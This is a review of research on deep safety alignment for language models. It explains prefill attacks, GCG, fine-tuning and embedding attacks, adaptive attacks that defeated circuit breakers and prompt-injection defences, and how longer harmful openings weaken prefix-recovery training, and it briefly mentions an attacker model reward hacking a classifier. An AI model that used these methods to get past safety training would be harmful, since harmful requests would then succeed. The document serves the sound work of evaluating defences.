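# How deep safety alignment methods for language models hold up under adaptive attacks and independent testing

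## What deep safety alignment is and what its authors first claimed

Deep safety alignment is a group of training methods that aim to keep chat models, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, safe even after they have begun a harmful response. A model trained this way should stop partway through a set of dangerous instructions and refuse to continue. Ordinary safety training does little to produce this behaviour because it mostly affects how a response starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this weakness shallow safety alignment and proposed deep safety alignment as a remedy. Over the following year, several other groups published methods with a similar aim and reported low attack success rates. These first rates came from the methods' own designers, and almost all were measured on open models with fewer than 10 billion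 parameters.

### From tokens to refusals

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes the user's request and the response so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response *y* to a request *x* is the product of these steps:

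$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. The formula does not depend on who wrote those tokens, so if somebody else supplies the first twenty, the model continues from them just as it would from its own.

A base model, which has only been pretrained on a large body of text, will often comply with a harmful request. Developers train it further to turn it into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example responses, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference-based training, they make it more likely to produce responses that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate higher. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

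In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the term autoregressive consistency for a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it began. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful response, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024), gave to each successive token of the responses. For both refusals and harmful responses, the probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off. So a harmful opening (the first part of a response that already complies) makes its own continuation likely, and the start of a refusal does the same, even in a model without safety training.

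The second half of that result may explain why safety training stays near the start. Training changes a model least where its predictions are already right. Lyu and colleagues show that if the base model gives each next refusal token a probability above 1 − ε from some position onward, the slopes relating the output probabilities to the raw scores beneath them have a squared size below 2ε. When ε is small, the training updates from those positions are small too, so nearly all the training falls on the first few tokens. The data fall short of this premise, though. The team defends probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, but at ε = 0.5 the bound places no restriction on the slopes. They present the measurement as a soft analogue of their assumption, which seems fair because it supports the direction of the effect without confirming the theorem.

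### Attacks, access and scores

A prefill attack exploits the opening of a response directly. The attacker writes a beginning that already complies with the request and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control the software that feeds it tokens. Some companies have also let customers prefill responses for legitimate purposes. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting cleanly formatted data and for keeping the model in character during role-play. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's release note, lists Claude 4.6 and later versions as no longer supporting prefill.

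An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, alter internal activations or retrain the model, while one with black-box access can only send prompts and read responses. Prefilling falls between the two, since it doesn't require gradients but does require more control than an ordinary chat window gives. The best-known white-box attack in this literature is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a compliant opening likely when appended to the request. Embedding-space attacks are less constrained because they optimise the continuous vectors that enter the model, which need not correspond to real tokens.

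Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests on which an attack obtains a response judged harmful, usually by another language model. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as successful attacks. Refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Researchers often measure it by searching for keywords. For example, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, searched the 50 tokens after a prefill for phrases such as "I cannot". The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model that produces gibberish has neither refused nor helped, and a response can contain "I cannot" and then help anyway.

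Three collections of test requests recur:

- HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions across 11 kinds of harmful use.
- AdvBench is the set of harmful requests on which the inventors of GCG evaluated their attack in 2023.
- HarmBench is a standardised framework that combines harmful behaviours with a range of black-box and white-box attacks, and has its own classifier for scoring responses.

### The 2024 finding

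Qi and colleagues began by observing that chat models' refusals tend to start with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT (2024) opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The team then started the corresponding base models' responses with similar phrases. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of requests that drew harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma-7B. Other refusal phrases worked less well, and the least effective left Llama's rate at 16.4%. Still, training could evidently produce most of a chat model's visible safety by changing only a few tokens at the start of its responses.

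To find out whether real training had done so, the team compared each chat model with its base model, position by position. This required harmful text, which the chat models would not readily write, so a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the 330 HEx-PHI instructions instead. The resulting pairs go by the name Harmful HEx-PHI. The team ran each answer through both models and computed, at every position, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree, and grows as the chat model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely. For a single answer, the divergence at position *k* is

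$$d_k = \sum_{v} p_k(v) \log \frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

Here *v* runs over the vocabulary, and $p_k(v)$ and $q_k(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to *v* as the next token, given the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. Averaging $d_k$ over all answers that reach position *k* gives one point on a curve. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a later alignment paper, uses the same average to measure the depth of its own training.

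For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, where the two were close. In an extreme case from the paper, the chat model gives the first token of a harmful answer probability 0, and the rest of the answer, given that token, probability 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces the answer on its own, but if someone supplies the first token, it produces all the rest.

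The attack results fitted the curve. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero without a prefill. The ASR rose to 42.1% when the response was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with forty.

Qi and colleagues attributed the pattern to gaps in training. People who write example responses do not naturally write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the model itself generates, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never occur and so are almost never penalised. The team explained other known attacks in the same way. In practice, GCG optimises for a compliant opening. Sampling repeatedly under unusual settings sometimes produces a response without the opening refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most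 at the first tokens, and raised the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

The finding dates from June 2024, and later papers treat it as established. *ShallowDefend* (2026) begins its analysis by describing current safety alignment as known to be shallow. *A2D* (2025) adapted the measurement to diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order, and found that the divergence also fades over their decoding steps. Newer models are still vulnerable in practice. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates on AdvBench from roughly 100% to below 10% in models that included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss (2025). *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefilling still works reliably across a wide range of recent open-weight models.

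The KL curve is limited as evidence because comparing a chat model with its base model captures everything that later training changed, including tone and format. Qi and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found a similar fade outside safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests that some of the pattern is specific to harmful content, since the base model's preferences survived at more tokens after harmful openings than in ordinary instructions. But it compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base model of a later release, Llama-3.1-8B, so the change of version may explain part of the gap. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence only as compatible with the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings.

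A high curve late in the response also does not prove that a model is robust, because the curve is an average over a fixed set of texts and an attacker can look for a text on which the two models still agree. *SAVeR$^2$* and *ShallowDefend* both present deeper or differently placed divergence as a merit of their training.

### Four kinds of remedy

For prefix-recovery training, Qi and colleagues built responses that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these alongside ordinary instructions. The method was clearly aimed at the prefill attack, but the team also expected it to help against other attacks that depend on getting past the first tokens. After training, divergence from the base model rose at later token positions. General usefulness fell slightly. The model's win rate dropped from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval,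 which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model.

Backtracking removes harmful text after the model has started writing it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to emit a special reset token when a partial response turns unsafe. The serving software discards everything up to that token, so the user sees only what comes after. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) let the model return to a point in the middle of the response and replace only the offending passage, which suits cases like one abusive comment in pages of useful code. The model has to repeat the passage before replacing it, so *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a token that gives the distance to go back instead. Backtracking is meant to counter any attack that gets a harmful response started, especially prefilling.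 The first two papers assume an attacker who has the weights and knows the method but cannot insert or suppress the special tokens. This assumption fits a model behind a company's interface better than one on the attacker's own computer.

Representation-level training works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between a model's layers. With circuit breakers, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, pushed the activations that accompany harmful text towards a direction at right angles to their original one, so that the model could not complete the harmful response, while keeping activations for ordinary text unchanged. They argue that this protects broadly because many different prompts can lead to a harmful output, but the model's internal representation of that output does not depend on the prompt, so the defence need not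 anticipate the attack. They intended it to work against unseen attacks in general, including embedding-space attacks. Latent adversarial training instead simulates failures. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used an optimiser to perturb the activations at the request's tokens until a harmful response became likely, and trained the model to refuse under that perturbation. They also wanted to protect against jailbreaks that the model had not been trained to resist. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the simulated failures cover too narrow a range of behaviour to provide that protection.

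Token-constrained fine-tuning is meant to defend against a different attacker, one who can retrain the model, for instance through a company's fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if safety resides in the first few tokens, the service can preserve it by keeping the model's predictions for those tokens close to the original model's and letting predictions for later tokens change freely. This protects the existing shallow alignment without deepening it, and it works only where the provider, not the attacker, chooses the training objective.

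### The original numbers

These papers all report a large drop in ASR, but their baselines differ. For prefix recovery and circuit breakers, the baseline is the original chat model before the extra training. Zhang and colleagues started with the base version of Llama-3-8B and compared backtracking with training on the same data without it, so their 85.0% describes a lightly trained research model, not Meta's chat release. Sel and colleagues compared against the instruction-tuned release, and their results table labels its figures "accuracy", although the text treats high values as failures. For token-constrained fine-tuning, both figures were measured after an attack, one with the ordinary objective and one with the constrained objective. The result of Sheshadri and colleagues needs the most care because the final model combined latent adversarial training with refusal training and adversarial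 training on embeddings. Refusal training alone had already reduced the prefill ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.8% to 13.5%, and the full combination reduced it to 6.8%.

The papers also use different judges. Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier and checked its verdicts by hand. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, and Sel and colleagues used Gemini 2.0. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader called StrongREJECT and warned that, in some cases, most of the successes it recorded may have been false positives. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any defence, the circuit-breaker paper reports a prefill ASR of 84.9% and the latent-training paper reports 48.8%. The attack is nominally the same in both, so the 36-point gap is a good reason to read each row of the table on its own.

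The authors differed in how confident they were in their defences. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that future adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, might defeat their methods. Zhang and colleagues built an attack against their own defence and found it about as effective as plain GCG, but still concluded that all their models were far from adequately robust. Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts by hand that jailbroke their Llama-3 model. Zou and colleagues made the strongest claims. They said their defence reliably interrupts harmful output even under strong attack. They also reported that a further model, Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other controls on representations, had an ASR of zero on every attack they ran except the embedding-space one, where it was 7.9%. They limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

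| Method | Paper | Model (release year) | Attack | ASR without the method | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-recovery training | Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefix-recovery training | Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prefix-recovery training | Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
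| Backtracking (reset) | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B (2024) | Prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Backtracking (reset) | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B (2024) | GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Backtracking (reset) | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B (2024) | The authors' adaptive attack | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| Backtracking (mid-response) | Sel and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B (2024) | Prefill on Harmful HEx-PHI | 61.0% | 5.7% |
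| Circuit breakers | Zou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | Prefill | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Circuit breakers | Zou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | Embedding-space | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Circuit breakers | Zou and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 (2023) | Embedding-space | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Latent adversarial training (combined) | Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | Prefill | 48.8% | 6.8% |
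| Latent adversarial training (combined) | Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | GCG | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| Token-constrained fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Token-constrained fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT (2024) | Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 81.6% | 1.9% |

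## What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. The table of original results contains only one clear example, the attack that Zhang and colleagues built against their own backtracking model. The rest are general-purpose attacks such as prefilling and GCG, and a low score against those does not show how well a defence would hold up against an attacker who had read the paper. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier, and much of the thinking about how to test language models comes from them.

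### Describing the attacker

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The goal might be any harmful response, a correct and usable answer to one particular request, or a single prompt that works on many requests. These goals differ a lot in difficulty, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which one the judge scored.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what an attacker may or may not know about a defence: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and any randomness in how the model runs. They think a convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,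 and More Measurable Objectives*, link this view to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge, since someone can know exactly how a company trained its model and still only be able to send it prompts. Some attackers can also prefill the response, see the probability the model assigns to each token, obtain the weights, or fine-tune the model. These kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale, because a customer of a fine-tuning service can retrain a model without seeing its weights.

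An attacker's budget covers queries, computing time and human effort, and automated attacks can use a lot of it. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the original GCG attack took 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one 20-token suffix.

Attacks also differ in how far they respond to the defence:

1. A static attack stays the same for every model. The evaluator reuses a fixed set of prompts or prefills.
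2. A transfer attack comes from an optimiser that worked on another model, often the undefended version of the same one.
3. A re-optimised attack repeats the search on the defended model but keeps the old objective. GCG, for instance, would still search for a compliant opening.
4. A redesigned attack changes the objective, the search or the form of the attack because of how the defence works. If a model has learned to recover from a compliant opening, the attacker can aim at something later in the response.

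Nasr and colleagues don't count an unmodified run of GCG as adaptive, even when it is run on the defended model. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to start after the defence is completely specified, use what is known about it, and respect only the limits of the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker may attack again. A badly designed adaptive attack can easily do worse than a good existing prompt, so redesigning an attack doesn't guarantee that it will be stronger than a static one.

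### Why a measured rate is only a lower bound

To call a model robust is to make a claim about the best attack that the threat model permits. Take *n* test requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of permitted attacks, and let $s(a, x)$ be 1 if attack *a* obtains a harmful response to request *x*, and 0 otherwise. The true ASR on these requests is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}^{*} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(a, x_i)$$

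An evaluator can run only some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, and the maximum over a subset can't exceed the maximum over the full set. The measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the true one, provided the judge counts only real successes. As Schwinn and colleagues explain, a mathematical certificate of robustness would supply an upper bound, but most certification methods have not scaled even to large image datasets, and language models make the problem harder. In practice, a successful attack proves that the model can fail on that request, but a failed attack is little evidence that the model would withstand other attacks.

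The formula takes the maximum over attacks for each request before summing, which matters when a paper reports several attacks separately. Suppose one attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests and another on 30. An attacker who can try both succeeds on 30 requests if the second attack's successes include all of the first's, and on 50 if the two sets don't overlap. The combined ASR is therefore between 30% and 50%, and the two averages alone can't narrow that range. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the best attack against it, which gives the combined figure directly.

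Repeated attempts raise the rate in a similar way. If each attempt at a request has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. An average of 2% could also mean that two requests in a hundred always succeed and the others never do. A hundred attempts at each request would then still succeed on only 2% of requests. Only success rates for individual requests can show which case applies.

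### What happened with image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the classifier now gets wrong. Defenders usually state their claims as robust accuracy. This is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a set amount, so a successful attack lowers it.

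Most strong attacks on classifiers follow a gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, which make the gradient useless to an attacker but leave the adversarial examples in place. Some defences used an operation with no useful derivative, some used randomness, and others used a computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The team replaced the operation with a smooth approximation, averaged over the randomness, or rewrote the problem in different variables. The modified attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

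One of the six defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which an optimiser generates attacks during training and the model learns from them. How well this works depends on the quality of those attacks. Another defence, thermometer encoding, recoded pixel values and trained the model against an attack suited to the new code. Its reported robust accuracy of 80% fell to 30% under a stronger attack, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Latent adversarial training also trains the model on simulated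 attacks, so its protection presumably depends on their quality too.

The paper lists several signs that an optimiser has got stuck. A gradient-free attack may beat a gradient-based one, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that the optimiser missed. Allowing larger changes to the input may not help the attacker, or an attacker with no limit on changes may still fail on some images.

Researchers responded to this kind of criticism, and by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them using only well-known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it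 to the new one.

A subtler mistake was to optimise the wrong quantity. One defence combined a classifier with a separate detector for each category, and accepted a picture only if the predicted category's detector approved it. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong categories' detectors, although only the predicted category's detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong category, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised the score of that category's detector. This cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had expected the defence to survive because its evaluation seemed so careful.

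Tramèr and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does about as well as one that ignores the defence. A defence that blended each picture with others before classifying it had 63.4% accuracy against an attack that ignored the blending, and about 57% against its designers' adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the undefended model's 42.5%. The same doubt applies to the backtracking model of Zhang and colleagues, because their adaptive attack did little better than plain GCG. The model may really be resistant, or the adaptive attack may have missed its weak point.

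### Testing the attack first

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a direct check on whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim. Their binarization test plants a weakness in the defended model and then runs the original attack to see whether it finds the weakness. For each test picture, the procedure is as follows:

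1. Make many altered copies of the picture, some well within the permitted amount of change and some exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, and skip the picture if it doesn't.
4. Run the original attack, starting from the unaltered picture.

The new classifier puts the unaltered picture in the first group and every copy at the limit in the second. Each of those copies is an adversarial example that the threat model allows, so a competent attack should find one. The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random guessing with roughly the same number of queries, because finding a weakness that random guesses find just as often doesn't show that an attack is competent.

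The team required a score of at least 0.95, and the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences fell short. One scored 0.04, meaning the attack missed a planted weakness 96% of the time. Some layers of the network had kept updating their statistics during the evaluation, which changed the model while the attack was running. When the team froze those layers and used more optimisation steps, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

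If an evaluation fails the test, its evidence is unreliable, but the defence may still work. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and two flawed evaluations passed. One used a sound attack but gave it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

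These checks don't transfer directly to language models. An attacker with no limit on changes to a picture can swap it for another one, so if the attack still fails, the evaluation must be faulty. Attackers on language models usually face no limit on wording, yet Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks still often fail, even on undefended models. Embedding-space attacks can partly serve as a sanity check. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest a test similar to the binarization test, in which the evaluator trains a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, then checks whether the attack can extract the key. The evaluator would know in advance that a successful input exists.

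### Twelve defences for language models

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test language-model defences, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences. Most of the twelve protect against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI system processes for its user. Two, circuit breakers and RPO, mainly address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

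Three of the defences (circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) change the model itself through training. Three others (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add text or markings to the prompt. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel tests whether a second model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text.

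The team used four families of attack. All of them propose a candidate, score it, keep the promising ones and try again:

- Gradient attacks follow the model's gradients, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train one language model to write prompts against another.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, and keep a varied pool of the best.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

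For each defence, the team picked whichever attacks seemed most likely to work. They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, and allowed the search attack up to 800 queries per scenario. The fixed attack in the table is AgentDojo's standard template.

| Defence | Kind | Model (release year) | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
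| None | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0% | 71% |
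| MELON | Secret check | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0% | 89% |
| None | – | Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trained into the model | Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 5% | 96% |

The team used reinforcement learning to attack the other four defences. Its success rate against RPO was 98%, compared with 96% for a gradient attack, and it succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported almost no missed injections, but the reinforcement learning attack evaded detection every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

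Fixed attacks can also make the underlying model look more robust than it is. With no defence, the fixed template had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% against GPT-5 Mini (2025), while the search attack had an ASR of 75%. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model for the search attack to break, with ASRs between 47% and 81% depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test this.

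The human results show that a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but competitors beat every challenge in the contest. On the 29 scenarios tested with both human attackers and the search attack, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%.

Circuit breakers are the only deep safety alignment method among the twelve. They had kept the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) below 10% against the prefill and embedding-space attacks in the table of original results, but Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench with reinforcement learning. Their attacking model received the methodology section of the circuit-breaker paper and had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The score for each attempt combined the probability that the defended model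 gave to a harmful target response with the verdict of HarmBench's classifier, so the attacker needed output probabilities but no gradients. An attack that optimises against a classifier may learn to fool the classifier instead of the model, and the team saw this kind of reward hacking in an early version of its StruQ attack. They say they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Their explanation is that training against a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones, as the image-classifier work had already found. That fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign well, but it fits circuit breakers less well, because Zou and colleagues designed them not to depend on anticipating the attack. The 100% result shows that the protection failed, but not why. The result also can't simply be extended to prefix-recovery training, backtracking, latent adversarial training or token-constrained fine-tuning,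 because none of these was among the twelve.

### Is this attacker realistic?

Few people who try to misuse a chatbot have read the paper behind its defence, and fewer can train a second model to attack it. A defence that fails against an expert with a cluster of processors could still stop most of the people who try. Companies also surround their models with filters, monitoring and limits on use. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers regard attacks on a model's internal activations as unrealistic, because these attacks require access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues partly accept these points and describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

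The usual argument for a generous threat model is that it shows where a mechanism stops working. A defence that holds against a strong attacker also holds against every weaker one covered by the same assumptions, whereas holding against a weak attacker doesn't show that it would hold against a stronger one. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, where an attack may need more than anyone can perform. But they don't think a day on a GPU cluster is enough to count. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has full access to it, and the deep alignment papers mostly used such models.

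The experiments give some idea of how much the strong assumptions matter. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of the paper and code, so secrecy would have prevented only a small share of the successful attacks. MetaSecAlign raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 for ordinary Llama-3.3-70B to 37, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded, but a person could still easily type 37 queries by hand.

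## Longer, reworded and relocated harmful openings against prefix-recovery training

An attacker can adapt to prefix-recovery training without an optimiser, although Nasr and colleagues did not attack this defence. Its designers reported that their training examples put at most 100 tokens of a harmful answer at the start of the response. An attacker who knows this and can prefill the response can write a longer opening, phrase it differently, or put the harmful text after a few sentences of refusal. Two later teams, each proposing a rival defence, tested length and position, and both found that recovery weakens when the opening differs from the training examples.

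### The training objective

Qi and colleagues started from 256 harmful requests. For each request *x* they collected a harmful answer *h*, written by a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had jailbroken through fine-tuning, and a refusal *r*, written by the original model. Training then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

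In the first term, $h_{\le k}$ is the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer. The term shrinks as the model assigns the refusal a higher probability after the request and those *k* tokens. The loss counts only the refusal tokens and uses the harmful tokens as context, so it trains the model to break off a harmful answer without training it to write one.

The second term preserves usefulness by penalising the model for drifting from its old behaviour on harmless requests. In this term, *x′* is an ordinary instruction and *y′* is the original model's response to it. The team set α to 0.2, which gives the recovery term a fifth of the total weight.

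The length of the harmful opening, *k*, varied between examples. Half the time it was 0, which made the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise the team drew it uniformly at random from 1 to 100. Ten passes through 256 requests make 2,560 draws, about half of them nonzero, so each length from 1 to 100 came up about 13 times on average, and the model was never trained on a longer opening.

The published prefill tests all fall within that range. At 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens, the trained model's ASR on Harmful HEx-PHI was 2.8%, 2.9%, 3.4% and 4.5%, far below the original model's at every length. On 330 requests, that is a rise from about 9 failures to about 15, which is small but larger than the variation between runs. These results can't show whether the model had learned to abandon harmful answers in general or only within the first 100 tokens.

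### Openings of hundreds of tokens

In October 2025, *Any-Depth Alignment* tested prefix-recovery training with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers of that length, so the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a misaligned GPT model. It complied with every request in AdvBench, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench (which contains 100 harmful behaviours) and the set that comes with the StrongREJECT grader. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and the researchers cut them off at the length they wanted for each opening.

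The model under test then continued from the opening, and the team counted a refusal only if its keyword search found one in the next 50 tokens. These refusal rates are therefore not directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' ASRs, which are based on GPT-4's judgments.

The team applied the test to a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) with prefix-recovery training. After 500 harmful tokens, this model refused 47.0% of HEx-PHI requests, 56.0% of JailbreakBench requests, 58.1% of AdvBench requests and 61.3% of StrongREJECT requests. Ordinary Gemma-2-9B-IT refused between 0% and 1.3%. In a separate experiment, the trained model refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens, the end of the range it was trained on. Its refusal rate was therefore roughly a third to a half lower at 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also report a refusal rate of about 40% for prefix-recovery training at 500 tokens,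 but they don't name the model. That rate is lower than all four Gemma results and may come from their Llama-2 model.

The training clearly carried over to longer openings to some extent, since a model that had only learned to refuse within 100 tokens would have done no better than ordinary Gemma at 500. But a provider could hardly rely on a defence that fails about half the time when an attacker just pastes in more text.

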